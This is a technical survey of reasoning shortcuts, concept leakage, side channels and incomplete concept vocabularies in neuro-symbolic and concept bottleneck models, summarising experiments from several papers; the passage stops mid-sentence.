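Takemura and colleagues have not found a general sufficient condition. They prove that checking for a unique solution is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every problem. But a standard logic solver took about half a second or less on each of eight rsbench tasks. The table gives the number of shortcuts it found.

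| Task | Any map | One-to-one maps only |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 1 | 1 |
| The four sums above | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 35 | 1 |
| Systems of equations with digits | 4 | 0 |
| Objects with the same shape and colour | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Patterns of shapes and colours | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| Driving, real images | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
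| Driving, computer-generated images | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The figures for the last four tasks are less informative because the researchers wrote between two and eight artificial examples instead of using the full training data, and stopped each search at 10,000 maps. They also reduced the number of concepts in the pattern task. Real training data would impose more constraints and might leave far fewer shortcuts.

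### Do trained models learn shortcuts?

Training may not find a shortcut that exists in theory. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether it does in three neuro-symbolic systems. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of the symbol combinations that lead to each answer. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true. The semantic loss penalises a network during training when its symbols and answers break the rules, but a neural layer produces the final answer.

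They first used two tasks whose training data included every combination of concepts: the parity of three bits and the sum of two digits. They trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All the parity models had learned shortcuts, as had between 83% and 100% of the addition models, depending on the system. When the researchers made the models process each bit or digit separately, none of them learned a shortcut. (A network that applies the same map to all three bits can't use the flip that works for two, because flipping all three reverses the parity.)

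Separate processing was not enough when the data had gaps. In the next task, training covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every training sum right. An F1 score is high only if a model finds most instances of each value and rarely reports that value by mistake. The researchers used F1 to measure both answers and concepts, and averaged the scores over ten runs.

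| System | F1 for answers | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1% | 0.1% |
| Semantic loss | 99.3% | 0.2% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1% | 0.3% |

Guessing among ten digits would give a concept score of around 10%, so a score near zero means the networks could tell the digits apart but consistently gave them the wrong values. The Logic Tensor Networks are the clearest example, because DeepProbLog had not fully learned the sums and the semantic loss doesn't compute its answers from the symbols.

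The researchers also trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Adding concept labels raised the concept score from 39.4% to 60.5% but lowered the action score from 71.4% to 68.2%. For some actions, the model trained without concept labels gave every scene the same combination of symbols. Shortcuts can't account for all the concept errors, since a network trained directly on the concept labels reached only 60.3%. Some of the labels were also poor, especially those needed for left turns.

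#### Results from rsbench

Bortolotti and colleagues used rsbench to compare five kinds of model on three tasks. The digit task again used pairs of even digits and pairs of odd digits. The pattern task asks whether several pictures follow the same pattern of shapes or colours. The driving task has the same concepts and actions as BDD-OIA but uses computer-generated images, so the researchers could also test the models under the ambulance rule. Each pair of numbers gives the average F1 score for answers, then for concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

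| Model | Digit sums | Patterns | Driving | Driving, answers under the ambulance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| CBM with a few concept labels | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
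| CLIP, a pretrained image model | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

On digit sums, the neuro-symbolic systems' answer scores differed considerably from those in the 2023 experiments, but their concept scores were again close to zero. DeepProbLog's concept collapse score, the share of concept values that a model never predicts, was 0.61, so it left about six of the ten digits unused.

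The ordinary network and CLIP contain no symbols or rules. The researchers extracted concepts from them afterwards with a separate technique, which can add noise, so these low concept scores are weaker evidence of a fault in the models themselves.

All five models did worse under the ambulance rule, as the theory predicts, but the size of the drop did not follow their concept scores. CLIP had the lowest concept score on the driving task and lost the least, 9 points, while DeepProbLog lost 18. The comparison did not include a model with correct concepts, so it can't show how much of the drop was due to shortcuts.

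### When the model learns the rules as well

The rules are fixed in all the counts above. A fitted module learns its rules from the same labels as the encoder, which allows a further kind of error. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call these errors joint reasoning shortcuts.

The learned symbols have no names, so swapping them is not in itself an error under the definition. An encoder can label every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 if the learned rules reverse the swap. But each symbol must correspond to exactly one true concept, and the rules must give the right answer for every combination of concepts, including those that never occurred in training. A model that gets all the training answers right but fails either requirement has learned a joint shortcut.

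Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data contain no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The encoder can reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and the learned rule can subtract the second value from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, with 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1. Both the concepts and the rule are simpler than the intended ones.

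Learning the rules greatly increases the number of shortcuts. For the odd-sum task with all pairs of digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. The figure of 64 looks too low. If one network classifies both digits, 108 maps preserve the parity of every digit and 72 reverse it. Excluding the correct map leaves 179 shortcuts. The joint shortcuts would still outnumber these by several hundred to one.

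Bortolotti and colleagues compared tasks with and without shortcuts. The table shows F1 scores for a CBM without concept labels and for Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns its concepts and a table of rules together. To score the learned rules, the researchers applied them to the true concepts and checked the answers.

| Task | Model | Answers | Concepts | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
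| Sum of two digits | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Is the sum odd? | CBM | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Is the sum odd? | Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| CLEVR scenes in three classes | CBM | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

When the task was the full sum, which allows no shortcuts if the model processes each digit separately, both models learned nearly perfect concepts and rules. When the labels showed only whether the sum was odd, the same kinds of model learned poor concepts from similar images. The images can't have been too difficult, so the cause must be the labels and the rules they permit. Deep Symbolic Learning used only two of the ten available digit symbols on the odd-sum task, which is all that parity requires. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules from the start, scored 0.99 for answers but only 0.43 for concepts.

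The researchers also trained the CBM on the data without even-then-odd pairs. It scored 0.99 on new images of the kinds of pairs it was trained on and 0.01 on even-then-odd pairs. Guessing would have scored much higher, so the model was systematically wrong about these pairs. Labelling every concept raised the score on them only to 0.40, because the labels didn't prevent the model from learning a wrong rule.

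### Explanations, later tasks and proofs

Shortcuts make explanations misleading even when the answer is right. If the car stops for a pedestrian and its trace reads "red light, therefore stop", the logic is valid, but there may be no traffic light in the scene. A passenger would notice the mistake, but an engineer who reads only the log would miss it and might conclude that the car had handled a junction correctly.

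The error can also spread when developers extend the model. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues consider a car that later learns to stop at stop signs. If its "red light" symbol already covers pedestrians, further training may add stop signs to it, because the car has to stop for all three. A developer who then wants the car to wait for a red light to change but move off after stopping at a stop sign will have no symbol that distinguishes the two.

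Formal verification uses automated reasoning to prove that a system always has some property, such as stopping when a pedestrian is on the road. Logic has no definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so neuro-symbolic verification takes the definition from a trained concept encoder. Using the ambulance's encoder, one could prove that the vehicle always stops when "pedestrian" is on. The proof would be trivially correct because the symbol is never on, and the ambulance would still drive at people.

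### Is a shortcut harmless if the task never changes?

According to Marconato and colleagues' survey, a model with a shortcut can be as good as one without if the user needs only accurate answers that comply with the rules. Systems that compute their answers from the symbols also still obey the rules as applied to those symbols, whatever the symbols mean. The dashcam results even suggest that learning correct concepts can make a model worse at the task, since adding concept labels lowered DeepProbLog's score for actions by about three points.

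This defence works for shortcuts that give the right answer for every combination of concepts. The flipped bits will never cause an XOR error, and the car that classifies pedestrians as red lights will never fail to stop because of that mistake.

It does not work for shortcuts that depend on gaps in the training data. The network that learned from four sums gets 3 + 4 wrong even though the rule is unchanged, and the CBM failed on almost every even-then-odd pair even though the question was the same. Only the inputs changed, so a test set with the same gaps as the training set will not reveal the problem.

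Developers therefore need to know whether the training data cover the concept combinations that will occur when the model is used. This is easy to check for two digits but much harder for driving. The 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA have about 2.1 million possible combinations, and the dataset has 16,082 training images. Many combinations can't occur, such as a road that is both clear and blocked, but the images cover less than 1% of the total. High accuracy on similar images is therefore weak evidence that a shortcut will remain harmless, even if the traffic rules never change.

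## How can correct concept labels hide extra information?

A reasoning shortcut produces wrong symbols, so enough concept labels would expose it. But leakage can occur even when every symbol matches its label, because a classifier can use differences between soft values that rounding removes. A symbolic module that takes only yes-or-no symbols never receives these differences, so it loses any accuracy that depended on them.

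### Cats and dogs with the same symbols

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". All the animals have both. Suppose half the images show cats, the encoder produces the values below, and the classifier answers "cat" whenever "fur" has the higher value.

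| Image | "Fur" | "Tail" | Rounded symbols | Answer from soft values | Answer after a person sets "fur" to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.93 | 0.83 | yes, yes | cat | cat |
| Dog | 0.83 | 0.93 | yes, yes | dog | cat |

The classifier gets every image right, and the concept accuracy is 100%. But after rounding, cats and dogs have the same row of symbols, so no module given only those symbols can get more than 50% right. A decision tree avoids using the extra information in the unrounded values only if its inputs are rounded. Otherwise, it could learn to answer "cat" when "fur" is above 0.88, and a reader might conclude that cats have more fur than dogs.

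Correcting concepts by hand can also cause errors. A person who sees that the dog has fur may accurately set "fur" to 1, but the answer then changes from "dog" to "cat". Havasi and colleagues explain that a correction overwrites the soft value and everything else it encoded.

Training can reward such a code. In joint training, the encoder and the classifier learn together by minimising

label loss + λ × concept loss,

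where λ is the weight on concept supervision. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If the encoder gave 0.93 to both concepts, the concept loss would be 0.145 per image, and lowering one of them to 0.83 raises it to 0.259. In return, the label loss can fall from 0.693, the cost of guessing between two classes, to almost zero. Leakage therefore lowers the total for any λ below about 6.

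### Evidence from x-rays and handwritten digits

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in CBMs that grade arthritis from knee x-rays. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts and compared each with an "oracle", a classifier that receives the true value of that concept. The oracles had root-mean-square errors of 0.59 to 0.80, while the jointly trained CBMs had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. A joint CBM with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so a single activation could carry nearly as much information about the grade as ten.

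Margeloiu and colleagues also trained sequential models, in which the encoder learns the concepts first and the classifier then learns from the encoder's predictions. Training doesn't reward this encoder for encoding the grade, and they judged the sequential models similar to the oracles. But the sequential models had slightly lower errors than the oracles for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other, which suggests that the sequential models leaked a little too.

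A month later, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage without joint training. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder to predict the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right value was always "no". A second network then learned to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two soft values. It was right 69% of the time, while the true concept values would allow at most 50%.

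Soft values can carry extra information because they depend on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "yes" and "no". Different-looking digits lie at different distances, even when all are on the "no" side. The values for "is a 4" largely preserved the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts leaked extra information. They divided the space of possible images with random planes and treated each plane as a concept, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones.

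| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

They conclude that hard concepts can also encode more than intended. But the numbers in the hard column could rise without leakage, because a hundred yes-or-no facts about an image help to identify the digit even if those facts are meaningless. Leakage accounts for the gap between the columns, which grows to 14 points.

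Hard values can also leak information if the encoder gets some symbols wrong in a pattern that reveals the class. Rounding therefore removes all the hidden information only when the rounded values are right.

In another experiment, the answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the CBM had concept labels for only two of them. Those two concepts determine the answer in half of the cases and the rest must be guessed, so accuracy from the concepts alone can be at most 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the limit at about 83%, which is too high.) The jointly trained CBM exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept activations also predicted whether the third number was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare activation for the missing concept did not stop the leakage.

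*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested the effect of rounding with artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the label. A CBM with soft concepts still achieved high accuracy, while one with hard concepts scored close to 50%.

### Measuring the extra information

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that predicted concepts give about the label beyond what the true concepts give:

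I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the true concepts, ĉ the predicted concepts and H the entropy. In the cat and dog example, the true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, and the soft values remove it. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, and rounding the soft values reduces it to zero.

To estimate the two entropies, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then compare how much probability each gives to the right label. They tested this on artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the real leakage fell, most consistently with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. A few estimates were negative, although the quantity being estimated cannot be. A weak classifier may also miss information that the CBM's own classifier can use, so a low estimate does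 not prove that nothing leaks.

Another measure, concept-task leakage, takes the information that a concept's predicted value gives about the label and subtracts the information that its true value gives. The score can miss leakage if the encoder also makes mistakes, because the information lost through mistakes offsets the information gained through leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) illustrates a different weakness. In one training run of each model, an ordinary CBM scored 0.0523 and an energy-based variant scored only 0.0017. The variant predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts contain little leaked information but also explain little about its answers.

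*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler score, which compares linear classifiers trained on predicted concepts with ones trained on true concepts. It counts any advantage of the predicted concepts as leakage. Unlike the impurity scores, which measure information about other concepts, it measures only information that helps predict the label.

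### Nothing in the loss forbids it

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires an activation to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't penalize any other information it contains. An activation for "fur" could encode the entire image without raising the loss.

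An alternative, the minimal CBM, penalizes the squared distance between each activation and a fixed target. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. A heavier penalty allows less variation in activation between images that share a concept.

To test for leakage, they withheld the labels of some properties and measured how much the activations revealed about those properties beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table shows this extra information as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the withheld properties. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, two collections of simple scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, which was not among the concepts. Each cell lists the result for an ordinary CBM, then for a minimal CBM with the heaviest penalty.

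| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100% / 100% | 99.9% / 24.9% | 28.1% / 0.0% |
| Shapes3D | 100% / 100% | 100.0% / 30.1% | 18.1% / 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 84.8% / 84.8% | 73.8% / 70.5% | 18.5% / 17.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 96.3% / 95.8% | 77.6% / 73.5% | 3.8% / 2.4% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 98.1% / 97.6% | 91.1% / 88.7% | 1.4% / 0.7% |

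The first two rows repeat the cat and dog example with trained networks. The ordinary CBMs predicted every concept correctly and classified nearly every shape correctly, although the concepts contain little information about shape. Two variants that reduce the concepts to yes-or-no values before the classifier uses them scored only 24.2% on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D, so most of the ordinary CBMs' accuracy came from leakage.

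The results for photographs are weaker. On CIFAR-10, the heaviest penalty lowered task accuracy by 3.3 points and removed less than one point of extra information. On CUB, the reduction was about as large as the variation between runs. The measure can also miss leakage. With a light penalty on Shapes3D, it fell to 2.5% while the model still identified every shape, because it covered only the withheld properties, which were the colours of the floor and walls, not shape.

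Almudévar and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with their true values, starting with those the model was least sure of. They set each replaced concept's activation to a typical high value for "yes" or low value for "no". On photographs, correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary CBM's error. Minimal CBMs with a light or medium penalty generally gained the most from corrections, especially when some concepts were left uncorrected. On AwA2, where none of the models held much extra information, corrections worked almost equally well for all of them.

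### Swapping encoders and classifiers

In the cat and dog example, the classifier depends on a habit of one particular encoder. Another training run might produce an encoder that gives dogs the higher value for "fur", and the first classifier would then get every animal wrong. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn this into a test. They train several CBMs independently with the same named concepts, then connect the encoder of model b to the classifier of model a. The swap drop is

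Δ(b→a) = accuracy of a's encoder with a's classifier − accuracy of b's encoder with a's classifier.

Each of their artificial images contains one circle, square or triangle, which is red, blue or green, small or large, and on the left or right. Shape, colour, size and position together give ten yes-or-no concepts. The task has five classes based on shape and colour. For each setting, they jointly trained five models, giving five matched pairs and 20 swapped ones. They also gave the classifiers the true concepts. In the table, "single" is ordinary joint training with one classifier, and "multi-head" is their alternative with several.

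| Weight on concept supervision (λ) | Training | Matched accuracy | Swapped accuracy | Agreement with true concepts | Classifier's accuracy on true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Single | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |
| 0.01 | Multi-head | 100.0% | 27.1% | 52.9% | 29.2% |
| 0.1 | Single | 100.0% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.1 | Multi-head | 100.0% | 48.6% | 62.3% | 48.2% |
| 1 | Single | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
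| 1 | Multi-head | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

Matched accuracy does not reveal the problem at any weight. But at a weight of 0.01, swapping the parts reduces accuracy to about chance level for five equally common classes. The swapped scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute this spread to the symbols being arranged differently in each run, so that a few pairs match by chance.

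The other columns help locate the fault. Agreement with true concepts tests the encoder alone, and accuracy on true concepts tests the classifier alone. Good agreement with a large swap drop would suggest that the classifier relies on extra information that the correct labels hide.

At weight 0.01, however, even the rounded symbols are wrong almost half the time. Their agreement of 51.6% is close to what tossing a coin for each concept would give. It is worse than answering "no" every time, which would score 60% because each image has exactly four of the ten concepts. This failure is closer to a joint reasoning shortcut than to the cat and dog example, and measuring ordinary concept accuracy would have revealed it.

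#### The same test on birds

On CUB, with 112 concepts and a weight of 1, the swap lowered average accuracy by only 0.49 points, from 70.7% for matched pairs to 70.2% for swapped ones. Encoders predicted 95.7% of the concept labels correctly, and classifiers given the true concepts identified 99.5% of the species. The weakest encoder scored around 67% with every classifier, including its own. Accuracy therefore depended on the quality of the encoder and hardly at all on which classifier it had trained with.

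The researchers also shuffled which concept went to which input of the classifier. Accuracy fell to about 0.5%, chance level for 200 species, so the classifiers were not just counting how many concepts were present.

This is good evidence against private codes, but the conditions made leakage unlikely. The true concepts already identify almost every species, so encoding extra information could barely improve accuracy. A swap also can't detect a code that every run learns. All the encoders started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same photographs. If they all gave cats the higher value for "fur", swapping them wouldn't lower accuracy. Comparing accuracy before and after rounding could reveal such a shared code, although rounding also discards the encoder's legitimate uncertainty.

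Good averages also hid disagreements about individual birds. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five encoders gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that its legs were grey. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species.

#### Training with several classifiers

In multi-head training, one encoder learns together with five classifiers, so a code that helps only one of them has less influence on the encoder. Linear classifiers trained on the same inputs would end up alike, so training sets a random 20% of each classifier's concept inputs to zero. This also discourages a classifier from relying on a single concept.

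At weight 0.1, multi-head training raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%. Further training that discouraged the classifiers from relying on unreliable concepts raised it to 50.5%. But agreement with the true concepts rose only from 56.6% to 62.3%, barely above the score for always answering "no". The encoders worked much better with one another's classifiers but did not come much closer to human concepts.

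At weight 0.01, the method made little difference, and at weight 1 there was no swap drop to reduce. On CUB, multi-head training gave slightly higher matched accuracy (71.4%) and a slightly larger swap drop (0.84 points), but both differences were within the variation between runs. In these experiments, giving reliable concept labels more weight was the more effective remedy.

### Can leakage be useful?

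*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the named concepts leave out something the label depends on. The paper calls this leakage benign when the model keeps the missing information separate from the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting a concept.

He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. One model had a classifier trained on true concepts, which limits leakage. The other, a hybrid, passed 500 unlabelled activations to its classifier along with the 22 concepts. The hybrid identified 73.31% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for the first model. Their average AUCs for predicting the concepts were almost equal, at 93.65% for the hybrid and 93.90% for the first model. The hybrid also did better across the full range of corrections.

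Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky models, including large hybrids trained in the ordinary way, almost stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing. He adds a training term that measures the label loss after every concept is set to its true value. To keep this loss low, the classifier has to use the corrected concepts, and the encoder has to store any missing information where corrections won't erase it. The code for cats and dogs would fail, because setting both concepts to 1 removes the only difference between them. With a heavy weight on the new term, the leaky models responded to corrections again.

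This answers the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but it is less clear whether it answers the complaint about explanations. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models' classifiers. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two separately trained copies of the less leaky model did (4.45). Without the new term, they shared only 2.01. But 500 smaller weights can still have a large combined effect, and the hybrid's lead of almost 26 points suggests they do.

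He replies that partial explanations are still useful, and that even without leakage, a model's concepts can't fully explain its predictions when some concepts are missing. The concepts in a leak-free model can't explain why a bird belongs to its species, but the model's answer depends only on the concept values it displays, so a person can trace a wrong answer back to them. A wrong answer from the hybrid may instead come from unnamed activations.

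A fixed symbolic module can't benefit from this kind of leakage, because its rules mention only the named concepts. Havasi and colleagues propose adding a few learned yes-or-no concepts to supply what is missing. A fitted module could use these as symbols, but people might not understand them. To judge whether they are needed, the researchers define a completeness score:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

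where x is the input. It gives the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts contain. For the cats and dogs it is 0, since "fur" and "tail" say nothing about which animal is in the picture. Mahinpei and colleagues similarly suggest treating a large gap between soft and hard accuracy as a reason to look for better concepts. For cats and dogs, a concept such as "retractable claws" would let even a fixed rule tell them apart.

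## When do human-like concepts fail a symbolic task?

Human-like concepts fail a symbolic task when they leave out something the answer depends on, when a word means something different in the rules than it did to the people who labelled the images, or when one human category covers cases that the rules treat differently. An encoder can then match every human label while the program still gives wrong answers. The supervised encoder's failures on Sudoku came instead from misreading some properties.

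### Three faults in one parcel depot

Suppose a program routes parcels, and its encoder reports the size, colour and condition of each parcel exactly as a person would.

Parcels containing batteries must go by road, and all others can fly. A sticker marks the ones with batteries, but the encoder has no concept for the sticker. Two small, brown, undamaged parcels can therefore have the same row of symbols but need different routes, so no module can route both correctly. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which is about predicting how long machines will keep working, treats such gaps as normal in industry. Engineers don't know every way a complex machine can wear out, and they lack labels for many of the ways they do know.

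The depot also has lockers 60 cm deep. A person might call an 80 cm poster tube "small" because it takes up little room in a van, but it won't fit in a locker. Similarly, a dented box counts as "damaged" for a gift shop, but not under a rule that returns broken goods to the sender. A fitted module can learn the sense its task requires, but only if other symbols distinguish the tube from a paperback that fits.

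Suppose postage depends on five equally common size bands, but people sort parcels into small (the two lowest bands), medium (the middle one) and large (the two highest). A module that receives only these three words can get the postage right for every medium parcel but only half of the others, or 60% overall. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a related effect in photographs. Enlarging the concept vocabulary helped more with bird species than with ImageNet, a collection covering many kinds of object, because telling species apart requires finer distinctions.

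Adding concepts to a vocabulary helps only if the encoder can detect them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* lists concepts that language models proposed for recognising birds in photographs, including "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10". People can understand both phrases, but a photograph can't show a voice, and Mohs hardness is a mineral scale that has nothing to do with birds.

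### Measuring what the concepts leave out

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a completeness score, which compares the best accuracy possible from the concepts alone with the accuracy of the model they are supposed to explain:

completeness = (A_c − A_r) / (A_f − A_r)

Here A_c is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores, A_f is the original model's accuracy, and A_r is the accuracy of guessing. If there are four equally common classes, the model is right 95% of the time, and the concept scores allow 81% accuracy, then completeness is (81 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 0.8. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the score can also be computed on a dataset's own labels, without a model. A low score then suggests that people should label more concepts.

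When one yes-or-no concept is used to predict a yes-or-no answer, the formula for A_c in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) reduces to the accuracy of a lookup table that maps each concept value to its most common answer.

The score therefore measures how well a fitted module could perform. It can be perfect even when a fixed rule fails because "large" has a different meaning in the rule. Leakage can also raise the score if the concepts have soft values, so researchers who want to assess the vocabulary itself should compute the score from human labels or rounded values.

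*CBM-Bench* (2026) instead measures whether a few concepts provide most of the evidence for a model's predictions. It ranks the concepts by how much hiding each one is expected to change the score of the right class, then hides them in that order. A second test starts with all of them hidden and restores them. A model does well if its accuracy falls quickly in the first test and recovers quickly in the second. This standard suits explanations that people have to read, but it may undervalue concepts for rules that need many facts at once. In XOR, for instance, restoring only one of the two bits doesn't help.

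### Side channels and what they cost

Many models deal with an incomplete vocabulary by adding a side channel, a path that carries information from the image to the answer without passing through the named concepts. The industrial models with the most incomplete concepts still predicted a machine's remaining life accurately because they had a side channel.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe these models with one formula:

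p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(z | x) × p(y | c, z)

Here x is the image and y is the answer. The sum covers all values of the concepts c and the side channel z. Replacing p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image switches the side channel off. The model's Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images for which its answer stays the same after this replacement. A score of 100% means the side channel never changes the answer.

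A completeness score can't replace this measurement. Suppose the concepts contain everything the task needs, but the final layer doesn't use them and instead computes the answer from a single unnamed activation. Completeness is still 1, because the concepts contain enough information to produce the answer. But a person who inspects the layer learns only that the answer depends on that activation.

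SIS can be high even when a model's concepts contribute nothing. If 90% of the right answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" with its side channel off will agree with an accurate model about 90% of the time. The score is also less precise than Debot and Marra suggest. For a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 images, they give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

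#### Faces and sums

Debot and Marra tested five kinds of side-channel model on two datasets. One was CelebA, about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, where the task was to predict "male", "young" and "attractive" from other attributes such as blond hair, which don't fully determine the answers. The other had pairs of handwritten digits to add, where the concepts are the digits and are sufficient to work out the sum.

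Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even for sums, which some of them could have computed from the concepts alone. Debot and Marra then penalized any difference during training between the answers with and without the side channel. With this penalty, models that passed the digits to a neural network stopped using the side channel and remained accurate.

On the digit sums, models with a simpler final stage were either accurate but dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. A linear layer, for example, can't compute XOR from two bits unless the side channel supplies "first bit only" and "second bit only" as extra inputs. The side channel then makes up for a weak module, even though the concept vocabulary is complete. One model with learned logical rules had the same problem until Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision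 tree, which made it nearly perfect on both accuracy and independence. Developers should therefore check whether a better module would solve the task with the existing concepts before they add a side channel.

On CelebA, the most accurate linear model trained with the penalty scored 84.75%, compared with 84.94% for the best one trained without it. The penalty shifted many of the largest weights for "young" from unnamed activations to concepts such as grey hair. The penalised model could still use the side channel for some faces, though, so the small loss of accuracy doesn't show how much would be lost by removing the channel.

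#### A side channel that chooses the rule

Some side channels look symbolic. Concept Memory Reasoner learns a set of logical rules, and a neural network selects which one to apply to each image. Deep Concept Reasoner generates a new rule for each image. Suppose all five of a task's concepts are present in an image and the right answer is "yes". The network might generate "yes if all five are present", "yes if the first is present" or just "yes". All three rules give the right answer, but the last ignores the concepts. A person can read the rule but can't find out why the network chose it.

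A proof about one of the system's rules covers only the images for which the network selects that rule, and the selection happens outside the logic.

Another option is to find the missing concepts and name them. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) searches lists of candidate concepts for ones that restore the lost accuracy. For the yellow-breasted chat, a bird, the first suggestions included "tree" and "melodious song". The tree may well be visible, but it is part of the bird's surroundings, and the song isn't in the picture. Choosing concepts because they restore accuracy can therefore fill gaps in the vocabulary with words that don't describe what the encoder detects.

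### When a missing concept upsets the others

A missing concept can also make the known ones appear to contradict each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both, and the traveller has no concept of depth to explain it.

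On a globe of radius 1, the two distances along the surface always add up to π. At depth d, the traveller moves on a smaller sphere, so the distances add up to π(1 − d). A symbolic solver with the rule "the distances add up to 3.14" would reject a diver's correct readings at depth 0.2, which add up to 2.51.

#### The task-aligned measure

To detect such conflicts, Parisini and colleagues compare directions in a network's internal activations. A CBM supplies one direction for each known concept, and a sparse autoencoder supplies many unnamed ones. Two known concepts A and B and an unnamed direction U are "frustrated" when

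sign of sim(A, B) ≠ sign of sim(A, U) × sim(B, U).

In the traveller's case, all three pairs are opposed, so sim(A, B) is negative, while the product on the right is positive because it multiplies two negatives. The frustration of a pair is the size of the largest conflicting product, so similarities of −0.8 and −0.5 to U would give 0.4. The overall score is the average frustration over all pairs of known concepts.

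The usual way to compute similarity is from the angle between two directions, but many directions have no effect on the answer. Parisini and colleagues instead train an ordinary neural network on the task and define

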